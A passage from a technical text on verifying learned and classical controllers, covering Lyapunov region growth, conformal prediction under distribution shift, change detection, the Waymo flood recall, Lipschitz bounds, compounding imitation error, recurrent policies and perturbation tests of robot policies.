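A simplified version for the example system shows how the region grows. Suppose the model's dx/dt may be wrong by up to 0.3 at any state, and the engineers already know that |x| ≤ 0.3 is safe. Beyond 0.5, the model's outward rate is |x| − 1, so the worst possible rate is |x| − 0.7 and the proof reaches |x| = 0.7. The engineers measure the rate there, on both sides of the target, and it matches the model. If the possible error grows by at most 0.1 for every 0.1 of distance from a measured state, the worst rate further out is now

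(|x| − 1) + (|x| − 0.7),

which is negative up to 0.85. A matching measurement at 0.85 extends the region to 0.925. Each measurement halves the distance to the true edge at 1 without taking the system past it.

Every region that the algorithm computes lies inside the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that several assumptions hold. The model error must be smooth, with a known bound on a norm that depends on the chosen Gaussian process. The target must be a steady state of the real system, and the measurement noise must have a known limit. The engineers must start with a valid V and a small region that they know to be safe, and they need a way to drive the system to each chosen state without leaving the certified region.

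Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated pendulum whose motor cannot recover it from angles beyond 30 degrees. Their starting model was linear, left out friction and assumed a mass of 0.10 kg instead of the true 0.15 kg. The region calculated from this model alone included unsafe states. After 100 measurements, the algorithm's region lay inside the true one. Berkenkamp and colleagues attribute the gap between the two to the margin Lτ, which a finer grid would reduce.

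The simulation does not test the proven guarantee, because it sets the multiplier √β to 2 instead of using the formula from the proof. That formula for β includes the term 300·γ·log³(n/δ), where γ measures how much n measurements can reveal about g. For 100 measurements and δ = 0.05, it gives a multiplier above 360 if γ is at least 1, which would make the certified region far smaller.

A measurement can also shrink the region by showing that V falls more slowly than the engineers thought. If a measurement lands well outside its confidence interval, the assumptions about noise or smoothness may be wrong, and the engineers should stop expanding the region until they know why.

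### Keeping old runs when conditions change

If the evaluator recorded the conditions of every run, some old runs may still form a valid sample. Suppose the example system passed 59 clean runs with *a* uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1.4, and then moves to a site where *a* is uniform between 1.1 and 1.4. About half the old runs, say 30, had *a* in the new range, and using only those raises the Clopper–Pearson limit from 5 to 9.5 per cent. A higher limit is appropriate, because the true failure probability doubles from 1.4 to 2.8 per cent. If the new site also had values above 1.4, no old run would cover them.

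Often nobody has recorded the condition that changed, or the evaluator does not know its new distribution. Much recent work on this problem starts from *conformal prediction*, which uses past errors to bound the next one.

### Split conformal prediction

In the *split* version, engineers build a predictor from one part of the data and keep the other part for calibration. They give each calibration run a score, such as the largest gap between the predicted and the actual path. To bound the score of the next run with probability 1 − α, they sort the n calibration scores and take the one in position

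k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

With 19 runs and α = 0.05, this is the 19th, or highest, score. If the next run comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest, whatever the distribution of the scores.

The 5 per cent limit in the previous section required 59 runs because it was a stronger guarantee. The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. For any one set of 19 runs, there is a 38 per cent chance that the next run's probability of exceeding the highest score is above 5 per cent. Engineers who want confidence in their own calibration set have to choose a higher score or collect more runs.

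The ranking argument requires *exchangeable* data, meaning every ordering of the runs is equally likely. Independent runs under fixed conditions are exchangeable. If the wind gets stronger after calibration, the next score is more likely to be the highest, and the bound no longer holds at the stated level. Successive moments within one run are not exchangeable either, because each state depends on the one before it.

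### Weighted and adaptive versions

Weighted conformal prediction gives more influence to the calibration scores that best represent the new conditions. If the evaluator knows how much more common each condition has become, that ratio can serve as the weight. The evaluator usually has to estimate the ratios, and errors can make the bound too low.

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) weights scores by age instead. The most recent score has weight ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on, with ρ below 1. The unknown next score has weight 1 and counts as infinitely large. The paper uses this weighting to keep a 38-gram quadrotor away from two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 m/s, while a neural network learns the effect of the wind in flight.

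Forgetting old data too quickly can make the bound infinite. With ρ = 0.95, the weights of all past scores always add up to less than 19, so the unknown score has more than 5 per cent of the total weight and a 95 per cent bound is infinite. With ρ = 0.99, 22 scores are enough for a finite bound. Pan and colleagues state that the resulting interval contains the true value with the full probability 1 − α, but with fixed weights this holds in general only for exchangeable data. For other data, the probability can fall short by an amount that depends on how far the older data differ from the new.

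*Adaptive* conformal inference makes no assumption about how the data change. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, give its rule as

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + γ(α − eₖ),

where α is the target rate of misses, αₖ is the level used at step k, γ is a step size, and eₖ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the predicted set and 0 otherwise. After a miss, αₖ falls and the next predicted set is larger. After a success, αₖ rises slightly.

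With a target of 5 per cent, γ = 0.01 and a starting level of 0.05, this rule allows at most 55 misses in the first 1,000 steps, whatever the conditions, but six of them could come in a row at the start of a storm. For a drone near a wall, the first may cause a crash. After the sixth, αₖ is below zero and the predicted set contains every possible outcome, so the next step cannot be a miss. However, a controller that must be safe against every outcome may have no safe action left.

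A long-run average guarantee suits repeated small errors that the system recovers from, such as briefly leaving the centre of a lane. For an error that would end the run, the evaluator needs a guarantee that holds for each run or at each moment.

Wu and colleagues add that the standard rule responds to a near miss and a disaster in the same way. They replace eₖ with eₖ·(1 + βc), where c is the violation's severity, from 0 to 1, and β sets how much severity counts. With β = 4, a violation of severity 0.5 counts as three misses. They report lower violation rates and costs than with the standard rule in all their experiments, but their guarantee still covers only long-run averages.

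| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Exchangeable runs | A bound on the next run, averaged over calibration sets |
| Weighted | Correct weights for the new conditions | The same, with a shortfall if the weights are wrong |
| Adaptive | Feedback after every step | The long-run share of misses |
| Cost-aware adaptive | Feedback and a measure of severity | The long-run share and average cost of violations |

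### Detecting a change

An evaluator may not know that conditions have changed. A *running-sum test* (CUSUM) can detect a small, lasting change by adding up deviations that each look normal on their own.

In the example, the system takes 0.92 time units to go from x = 0.8 to x = 0.5 when a = 1, and 1.20 when a = 1.1. Suppose measurement noise makes these times vary with a standard deviation of 0.28. A rise in a from 1 to 1.1 then shifts the average by one standard deviation, and the controller still meets its requirement. For each run k, the evaluator computes z, the number of standard deviations by which the time exceeds 0.92, and updates

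Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + zₖ − 0.5).

The alarm goes off when S passes 5. Under nominal conditions, S tends to fall by 0.5 per run and stays near zero. With a = 1.1, it rises by 0.5 per run on average and reaches 5 after about ten runs. If the noise is normally distributed, a false alarm occurs about once in 930 runs. A simpler test reacts only when a single run's time is more than three standard deviations above average. It gives a false alarm once in 741 runs and needs about 44 runs to detect the same change.

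After an alarm, the evaluator should stop pooling new runs with old ones. The alarm does not give the failure probability under the new conditions. A slow drift may also go unnoticed if the evaluator keeps updating the nominal average.

For learned controllers, the choice of signal matters as much as the test. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, compare two signals on 21 trained policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. One signal is the reward. The other is a set of four information measures, led by *bipredictability*:

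I(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)).

S is the observation, A is the action, and S′ is the next observation. H measures how unpredictable each one is, and I measures how much knowing S and A together reduces the uncertainty about S′. Anyone who can record observations and actions can compute this ratio without access to the network.

Each policy ran for 50 episodes, with a perturbation starting at episode 15. The 168 trials covered eight perturbations, including 1 to 4 per cent noise on the actions, 1 or 3 per cent noise on the observations, a force of 5 or 10 newtons on the torso along one axis, and 10 per cent more gravity. A perturbation counted as detected if any signal moved more than three standard deviations from its average over the first 14 episodes. The four information measures together detected the perturbation in 89.3 per cent of trials, compared with 44.0 per cent for the reward.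 The median delay was 42 measurement windows, or about two episodes, for the information measures and 184 windows for the reward.

These figures do not show that the information measures are the better alarm, because Hafez and colleagues did not measure false alarms on separate unperturbed runs. Each trial had about 700 windows after the perturbation began, and any of four measures could trigger a detection in any window, so some of the 89.3 per cent may be due to chance crossings. Each measure alone detected between 69 and 73 per cent.

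The comparison also counts every perturbation as something to detect, whether or not it made the controller worse. If a policy runs normally with 1 per cent noise, there is no drop in reward to detect. An operator would want to know separately how often each signal warned of a later failure, how often it flagged a harmless change and how often it raised an alarm when nothing had changed.

### Why a new controller loses the old bound

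Suppose engineers lower the gain of the example controller from 2 to 1.5. At x = 0.8 the motor still pushes at full strength, so the system tolerates the same drift rate of 1.25 and the same disturbance of 0.2. But the sensor error it tolerates falls from 0.45 to 0.30, so successful runs of the old controller with a sensor error of 0.4 would give false confidence in the new one.

Measurements of the physical system, such as the drift rate and the motor's strength, remain valid. Berkenkamp and colleagues learn the model error under one fixed controller. Engineers who expect to change the controller can instead model the error as a function of both state and action, so that they can reuse the data. Old failures remain useful as test cases, although passing them does not show that the update introduced no new ones.

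A new controller can change its surroundings too. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car. Crossings recorded with the slow car are not exchangeable with what the pedestrian does when new software makes the car accelerate. The car's safety distance depends on the pedestrian's behaviour, which depends on how the car drives.

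The same problem arises without a pedestrian when engineers calibrate a controller's safety margin on data from the previous controller's runs. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which doing this turns a safe system into one that always fails. The state x must stay at or above 0, and runs start between 0 and 1. The model is dx/dt = u, but the real system obeys dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, so every action moves x in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

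The old controller always applies u = −0.3. This moves the real system away from 0, so every run is safe. The engineers record the largest model error in each run and take the 90 per cent quantile, about 1.34, as the error the new controller must withstand. According to the wrong model, withstanding an error that large requires a strong upward push, so the new controller applies u = 1.34 − 0.5x.

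That push drives the real system downwards. At x = 0.5, the action is 1.09 and the model error is 2.7, twice the calibrated bound. Every run crosses 0 within 0.75 time units. The calibrated bound was correct for the old controller, whose actions were never large enough to reveal how wrong the model was.

### Budgeting the change between updates

The 2026 paper's remedy is to limit in advance how much an update can increase the model error. The controller has a margin r, the model error that it is built to withstand, and each update changes r. The engineers run the current controller, with margin r_old, and calibrate a bound q on its model error. They then choose the smallest r_new that satisfies

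r_new ≥ q + κ·|r_new − r_old|.

κ limits how much the model error of a run can rise per unit change in r. The second term, the *shift budget*, accounts in advance for the effect of the update.

Suppose r_old = 1, q = 0.8 and κ = 0.3. Recalibration without a budget would set the margin to 0.8. The rule gives 0.846, because lowering the margin by 0.154 may raise the error by up to 0.046. If q were 1.1, the margin would have to rise to 1.143. Both solutions have a closed form when κ is below 1, but the proof that the margin converges over repeated updates requires κ below 1/3.

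The calibration also guards against an unlucky sample. In the paper's simulated pendulum example, with 200 calibration runs and α = 0.1, plain split conformal prediction would use the 181st score. The stricter formula uses the 196th, which gives 90 per cent confidence in the bound for that calibration set.

In a second experiment, a simulated robot crossed a maze of 17 round obstacles, and the engineers updated its controller over 20 episodes. The table shows how often the model error stayed within the margin.

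| Method | Runs within the margin (target 90%) |
|---|---|
| Calibrate once and never again | 66.8% |
| Recalibrate each time without a budget | 87.2% |
| Recalibrate with a shift budget | 99.8% |

The experiment shows that ordinary recalibration can invalidate a bound, but none of the three methods caused a collision, so it does not show that recalibration made this robot unsafe. The 99.8 per cent figure also suggests that the margin was larger than the target required.

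The main difficulty is finding κ. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive it from limits on how sharply the real system, the model and the controller respond to small changes, and the resulting bound grows exponentially with the length of the run. Engineers can estimate part of it from data, but this makes the result somewhat less certain. If κ is too large, there may be no useful update that satisfies the rule, in which case the engineers have to test the new controller from the beginning.

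### What one confirmed failure changes

Before revising the measure, the evaluator should confirm the failure by checking the recording, the software version and the conditions, and by repeating the run if that is safe. A run outside the operating region doesn't count towards the failure probability, though it may show that the region needs a clearer boundary.

Suppose the real version of the example system exceeds 0.9 in a run with a = 1.08 and a steady disturbance of 0.06. The model predicts that the system would cope, because 0.8·1.08 + 0.06 = 0.924 < 1. The run's conditions are a distance of 0.10 from the nominal point.

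| Measure | Before | After | Effect of later clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius | Between 0.156 and 0.164 in the model | At most 0.10 for the real system | None |
| Certificate | Covers all deviations with 0.8a + w ≤ 1 | Does not apply to the real system | None, until engineers correct the false assumption |
| Failure probability, 95% limit | 4.9% | 5.8% | 13 clean runs bring it back below 5% |

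A single failure lowers the radius immediately because it sets an upper bound. It barely changes the probability, since one failure in 79 runs is compatible with a fairly reliable controller.

After a failure inside the certified set, the evaluator can't rely on the certificate for the real system anywhere in the set, even far from the failure, because they don't yet know which assumption was false. Suppose the engineers find that the motor can push only with strength 0.9. The proof then works again for 0.8a + w ≤ 0.9, and the proven radius is 0.078. A failure outside the certified set would not have invalidated the certificate, which never covered those conditions.

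If the engineers replace the motor or change the controller, they should keep the failure in the old system's record. The repaired system needs its own count, starting at zero.

### The Waymo flood recall

In May 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo filed a recall with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a higher-speed road might "slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, with an estimated defect rate of 100 per cent, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). It followed an incident on 20 April, when an empty car entered a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit.

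A failure probability per trip would hardly have shown the problem. Waymo said it provided over half a million trips a week, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026), which would be about two million in April. WPXI also mentions an empty Waymo car that had to be pulled from high water on 4 April. Even if both incidents had the same cause, the rate would be about one failure per million trips. But nearly all those trips would have been on roads without floods. The failure rate among trips that met deep water on a fast road could have been thousands of times higher, but the published figures do not include the number of such trips.

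A radius changes differently. If an evaluator measured deviations by the depth of water on a fast road, the incident would cap the radius at the depth the car encountered, regardless of how many dry trips came before. Any certificate that assumed the car stops when it detects such a flood would also no longer be justified, because according to the filing, the cars may detect the water and still drive on.

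Waymo first responded by narrowing the operating region. According to a letter from NHTSA (2026), an interim remedy tightened the weather limits on operation and updated the maps, and all affected vehicles had received it by 20 April. If the driving software otherwise stayed the same, old trips in weather and places that are still permitted remain valid evidence for the smaller region. Waymo would have to exclude trips that the new limits forbid, including those without failures, or its failure rate would partly reflect conditions the cars no longer drive in.

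The permanent remedy is still under development, according to the letter. If it changes how the car responds to water, Waymo will need new tests of that response, in simulated floods or on a closed track. Earlier trips on dry roads would count as evidence only to the extent that Waymo can show the new software drives on those roads as the old software did.

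## Why a learned controller can fail inside a region that looked safe

Tests cover particular states and conditions, and the evaluator usually assumes that the controller behaves similarly between them. This assumption holds for a linear controller such as u = −2x but may fail for a trained network, because training constrains the network's output mainly where there were data.

### A fault between the test points

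Suppose a network copies the example controller exactly, except that its output is zero when x is strictly between 0.60 and 0.62. It has the same linear margins at x = 0 as the example controller, because those margins depend only on behaviour near zero. Comparing the two controllers' actions on a grid of spacing 0.05 also shows no difference, because the nearest grid points are 0.60 and 0.65.

A nominal run from x = 0.8 moves inwards and reaches 0.62 after 0.64 time units. Just below 0.62 the motor stops, and x drifts outwards at a rate of about 0.62. Just above it, the full push moves x back inwards at a rate of 0.38, so the system sticks at 0.62. Every run that starts between 0.60 and 1 ends there, so the region of attraction on that side now extends to 0.60 instead of 1. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (2025) calls such places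 "trap" states.

| Check | Result | Reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Linear margins at x = 0 | Same as the original | No |
| Actions on a grid of spacing 0.05 | All match the original | No |
| Staying within 0.9, run from 0.8 | Met, with an STL value of 0.10 | No |
| Position after three time units, run from 0.8 | 0.62 instead of 0.06 | Yes |

The tolerated set for staying within 0.9 is still 0.8a + w ≤ 1, so the robustness radius hasn't changed either. The fault affects the result only if the system is also required to approach its target. If x must come within 0.1 of zero in three time units, the run from 0.8 has an STL value of −0.52. The controller then fails at the nominal point, so its radius is zero.

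Full runs are more likely to reveal the fault than checks of single actions. If an evaluator checks the action at 59 random states between −0.8 and 0.8, there is a 48 per cent chance that none of them falls in the gap. But 12.5 per cent of runs from random starts get stuck, so the chance that 59 full runs all miss the fault is less than 1 in 2,000.

The simulator also needs a short time step. If it updates the action every 0.1 time units, the run from 0.8 jumps from 0.636 to 0.597 and misses the gap. Full runs are less likely to find a fault in systems with many state variables. In the example, a run from 0.8 has to pass through every value on its way to zero, but with ten state variables it could go around a small faulty region.

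Bounding the rate of change of V = x² over whole boxes, as in the proofs described earlier, finds the fault however narrow it is, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of state variables.

### Steep and discontinuous responses

If a controller has *Lipschitz constant* L, its actions for any two observations differ by at most L times the distance between the observations. A controller whose action jumps has no finite L. Most neural networks are continuous, but their output can change almost as abruptly. For example, a network whose output rises from −1 to 0 when the observation changes by 0.001 has an L of at least 1,000.

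If the evaluator knows L, a grid check can cover the states in between. Suppose the network gives the correct action of −1 at 0.75 and 0.80. Between them, its push could weaken most at the midpoint, by up to 0.025L. The system drifts outwards there at a rate of 0.775, so the push must weaken by less than 0.225 to overcome the drift. If L is below 9, no run can stall between 0.5 and 0.8. With L = 100, the same guarantee needs a grid spacing of about 0.004.

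L is hard to find. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) gives the standard upper bound, which multiplies the constants of the network's layers. For the two-neuron version of the example controller, the layers have constants of 2.83 and 1.41, so the bound is 4, although the true constant is 2. In deep networks, the overestimate multiplies across layers, so if each of eight layers contributed a factor 1.5 times too large, the bound would be about 26 times too large.

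Measuring a controller's steepness only at chosen states can miss steeper parts elsewhere. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) reports such measurements for robot policies with three network architectures, each trained in two ways. The values ranged from 0.22 to 1.33 on Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, and from 11.4 to 15.4 on a task with several kitchen chores. These values depend on how each task scales its observations and actions, so the higher ones don't show that the kitchen policies are less robust.

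Engineers can instead fix the constant during training. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) sets it to a chosen level and notes that even a loose upper bound is enough for a robustness certificate. But limiting the constant weakens the controller. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the bound must be large enough to leave the policy sufficient control authority. In the example, a network with L = 1.1 and zero output at x = 0 can push with at most 0.88 at x = 0.8. It could tolerate a drift rate of at most 1.1, compared with 1.25 for the original controller.

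A single constant also sets the same limit in every direction, although a robot may need to respond sharply to a tilt and only gently to a push on the arm. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier work on humanoid robots typically used such a uniform bound, mainly to reduce oscillation.

### Small changes that do the most harm

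A sensor error that changes at every moment can trigger a fault that a constant error would not. The original example controller tolerates either kind up to 0.45. The faulty copy also tolerates constant errors up to 0.45 but fails under changing errors just above 0.28. From x = 0.8, an attacker can keep the reading between 0.60 and 0.62 while the real state drifts to 0.9, and the motor never pushes back.

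Research on attacks against learned policies began around 2017, when several groups showed that small, deliberate changes to observations could ruin a policy's performance. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that one tiny change to the state can change the rest of a run. They trained policies with three algorithms on seven simulated tasks. In one walking task, two runs whose starting torso angles differed by 0.0005 degrees diverged after about 50 steps.

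The gap between two almost identical runs grows roughly as e^(λt), where λ is the *maximal Lyapunov exponent*. The runs separate if λ is positive and converge if it is negative. The measured exponents were positive for all three algorithms on the four most complex tasks.

*GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) presents a later method that lowers the exponent through a second phase of training. The method runs the trained policy from 128 starting states and keeps the run with the highest reward as a reference. It then trains the policy further, rewarding it for staying close to that run and keeping pace with it. Young and Pugeault tested this on policies trained with PPO and SAC, another common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table shows four of the twelve results, with rewards out of a possible 1,000.

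| Policy and task | Exponent before | Exponent after | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, Humanoid Walk | 0.1918 | 0.0034 | 919.6 | 939.7 |
| SAC, Walker Run | 0.0841 | 0.0106 | 758.8 | 735.1 |
| PPO, Walker Walk | 0.0455 | 0.0526 | 960.5 | 903.8 |
| PPO, Humanoid Walk | 0.0117 | 0.0048 | 27.6 | 3.7 |

A gap of 0.0001 would grow to 1 in about 48 steps at an exponent of 0.1918 per step, but would grow only thirtyfold in 1,000 steps at 0.0034. Young and Pugeault report a roughly tenfold improvement for both algorithms, but their figures support this only for SAC. For PPO, the exponent fell by a factor of 3.2 at most, and it rose in one task. Young and Pugeault also warn that the policy may not converge if it starts far from the starting states used to choose the reference run.

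The exponent doesn't show whether the controller meets its requirement. The first SAC policy had the highest exponent in the table but walked well on average, while the PPO policy on Humanoid Walk had a low exponent and hardly walked. The exponent can also fail to reveal a boundary between two outcomes. In the faulty example, a run that starts at 0.60 returns to zero, while one that starts at 0.6001 ends at 0.62. Neighbouring runs on the same side of the boundary eventually converge, so the exponent is negative on both sides.

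### Errors that grow around the loop

A cloned policy's small errors can accumulate in the closed loop. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this *compounding error* can grow exponentially with the length of the run. The result applies to smooth, deterministic policies, even when the system is stable both with the expert and with no controller at all.

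Their proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each has two state variables, but the relevant demonstrations show only how the expert responds to the second. Copying that response cancels the link between the variables, and one of the systems needs that link to be stable. In one version, each step then multiplies an error in the first variable by 1.5 + k in one system and by −0.875 + k in the other, where k is the policy's response to that variable.

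Stability requires a factor between −1 and 1. No k satisfies this for both systems, because their factors always differ by 2.375. The best compromise is k = −0.3125, where both factors have size 1.19. An error of 0.001 then grows to 0.24 in 32 steps. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because the policy's designer cannot tell from them which system is the real one.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a system of this type, with 32-step runs. During training, the error on held-out demonstrations fell while closed-loop drift rose. Random actions did better than every trained policy because the system recovers from them by itself. An evaluator who chose the version with the lowest imitation error could therefore have picked one of those that performed worst in closed loop.

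It has been proved that when a system is unstable without control, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can always avoid exponential growth. The theorem requires enough state variables, and it does not apply to some single-variable systems, such as the example.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without looking at new observations. This interrupts the feedback that amplifies errors, but it works only if the system is stable without control. The system in the example is unstable, so any difference from the planned state would grow by 65 per cent during a chunk of 0.5 time units.

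For unstable systems, they recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations, so that the recordings show how the expert recovers. In a simulated running task, adding enough noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly ask the expert to correct the policy. The drawback is that the expert has to drive the real system off course. In the example at x = 0.8, noise that weakens the push by more than 0.2 moves the system outwards.

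Researchers disagree about why chunking helps in practice. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that human experts rely on memory, such as how long they have paused, while a policy that sees only the last one or two frames has no such memory. A long chunk lets the policy reproduce some of the behaviour that depends on it. They trained policies on four simulated tasks and varied the number of actions per chunk from 1 to 15. When a scripted expert used only the current state, replanning after every action generally worked best.

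They found that compounding errors also mattered, but much less than the expert's use of memory. They trained each policy on at least 200 demonstrations, and compounding errors may matter more with fewer. Policies that saw a long enough history no longer benefited from long chunks. An evaluator should still test a policy with the chunk length it will use in operation, because the policy cannot respond to a gust until the current chunk ends.

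### Controllers with memory

A *recurrent* policy chooses each action from the latest observation and its *hidden state*, a list of numbers it updates at every step. Two runs that reach the same physical state can therefore continue differently if their hidden states differ.

Suppose the example controller stores an estimate b of its sensor's offset and applies u = −2(x − b), with the usual limit on the motor. If b starts at zero, every nominal run meets the requirement. If an earlier run has left b at 0.5 and the controller does not correct it, the system drifts towards x = 1 and passes 0.9, even when it starts at x = 0.3. The operating region therefore needs limits on b as well as x.

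The evaluator has to know which hidden states can occur. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) record the hidden states that arise at each position during training. They train a classifier to recognise feasible ones, sample many hidden states, discard those the classifier rejects, and count how many of the rest lead to a forbidden action.

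The experiments cover ten policies for each of three navigation tasks, in which an agent must cross a grid without hitting obstacles. The table compares estimates of the share from a million samples with exact values from a slower method that uses the same classifier.

| Grid | Share leading to collision, sampled | Error limit at 99% confidence | Share, exact method | Time, exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
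| 4 × 4 | 1.42% | 1.0 points | 1.43% | 216 s |
| 8 × 8 | 13.37% | 1.05 points | 13.01% | 1,051 s |
| 16 × 16 | 0.79% | 2.61 points | none | stopped after 45 minutes |

The sampling itself took less than 0.03 seconds in each case. On the 8 × 8 grid, about 13 per cent of feasible hidden states led to a collision, although the policies had performed well in training. Without the classifier, the estimate would have been 21 per cent, because many of the sampled hidden states could never occur. The result for the largest grid is less reassuring than it looks, since the true share of collisions could be as high as 3.4 per cent within the error limit.

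These figures are not collision rates, because the method gives every feasible hidden state the same weight, however rarely it arises. The classifier reflects only the histories that occurred in training. The method covers only discrete states, actions and observations, so for a robot with continuous motion, the evaluator would first have to divide the states into cells.

Memory can also make a policy more stable. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the hidden state and the surroundings as one joint state. Several kinds of recurrent network, trained on mazes and video games, settled into repeating cycles and soon returned to the same cycle after a disturbance to either the surroundings or the hidden state. The collisions on the 8 × 8 grid are compatible with this result, because a policy can recover from small disturbances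 around its usual cycle and still fail when its hidden state is far from that cycle.

An easier precaution is to reset the memory at the start of every run, so that tests and operation begin from the same hidden state. However, the reset erases what the controller had learned about current conditions, and runs can still develop different histories afterward.

### Camera images

Robustness tests for image-based controllers often limit how much the pixel values can change, but the size of that change can be a poor measure of what has changed in the scene. Suppose a greyscale image has 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255. If the sun comes out and every pixel brightens by 10, the Euclidean distance between the old and new images is 1,000. If a distant pedestrian appears and changes 20 pixels by 150 each, the distance is 671. A limit large enough to include the harmless change in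 light would therefore also include the pedestrian.

Under the maximum norm, these two changes have sizes 10 and 150, which reverses their order. But if the camera moves sideways enough to shift the image by one pixel, pixel values at the edges of a white road marking may change by 200, so a harmless movement counts as a larger change than the pedestrian.

An experiment with a simpler kind of input shows that a numerical limit on input changes may give little protection. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) tested several policies in a cooking game where one policy controls two cooks. One was trained with RADIAL, a method that prepares a policy for small changes in its inputs, here up to 1/255. Wang and Liu then placed up to three extra items, such as onions or dishes, in the kitchen.

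Across six kitchens, random placements lowered the RADIAL policy's average score by 49 to 87 per cent, and placements chosen to cause failure lowered it by 62 to 93 per cent. An extra onion is a minor change to a kitchen, but it can change an input by far more than 1/255. The policy received a coded map of the kitchen instead of camera images, so the experiment supports the point about distance but doesn't show how large the effect would be for a camera.

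Wang and Liu measure deviations by the smallest number of placements that produces the new kitchen. An evaluator of a camera-based controller can similarly vary physical quantities, such as the sun's position or the camera's height, and generate an image for each setting. This requires a simulator that renders realistic images, and the result covers only the quantities the evaluator thought to vary.

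### Training on the tests

Engineers often add failures found in testing to the training data, which can raise the test score without improving the controller elsewhere. If the faulty example controller is tested only from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, it passes every test, and more training from those starting points need not correct its fault.

Wang and Liu's defence shows both the benefit and the limits of such training. They took policies that had learned the game, retrained them on five harmful and five random kitchen arrangements together with the original one, and tested them again. For the policies that did best in the unchanged kitchens, random placements still lowered the average score by 15 to 50 per cent, and harmful ones by 32 to 83 per cent. That was far better than without the defence, but anyone who looked only at the score on the training arrangements would have missed the remaining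 weakness. The retraining was also long, at 8 million steps compared with 10 million for the original training.

Training directly on a robustness measure can have a similar effect. Young and Pugeault (2024) added a penalty to Dreamer V3's training, one of the three algorithms they studied, to lower its Lyapunov exponent. They then tested the policies with random noise in the observations.

| Task | Exponent before | Exponent after | Performance under noise |
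|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | about the same |
| Walker Walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | better |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | better |

The exponent fell most on Walker Stand, where noise tolerance hardly changed. On Cartpole Swingup, the exponent rose and noise tolerance improved. With three training runs per task, some of these differences may be due to chance, but a lower exponent did not reliably indicate better noise tolerance.

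An evaluator can guard against this by keeping some test conditions secret from the engineers and by searching for failures again after every round of training. Each new search should also use a measure that the training did not optimise, such as whether full runs reach the target. Each search takes about as much work as the first, and once its failures are in the training data, the evaluator has to find new ones for the next evaluation.

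## What perturbation tests have found in learned policies

A perturbation test runs a trained policy under nominal conditions and then under a fixed list of changed ones, such as a moved camera or stronger gravity. The result is usually a success rate for each change. That rate measures performance under the conditions the test's designers chose, and it doesn't show the smallest change that would make the policy fail.

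Large tests published since 2025 provide evidence on whether nominal success predicts success under change, whether tolerance of one change carries over to another, whether results under single changes predict results under combined ones, and whether the ranking of policies depends on the measure.

### Success before and after a change

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs robot movements. LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many of these models succeed over 90% of the time. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten VLAs, changing one of seven factors at a time.

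Some of the changes were large. The tests moved the outside camera to as much as twice its original distance, shifted it within cones of 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. They changed the arm's starting joint positions by 0.1 to 0.5, or about 6 to 29 degrees if the unit is radians. They also varied the lighting, background textures, image noise, object layout and wording of the instruction. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for six of the models.

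| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Wording | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 81.5 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 73.2 | 72.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 71.8 | 34.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 70.3 |
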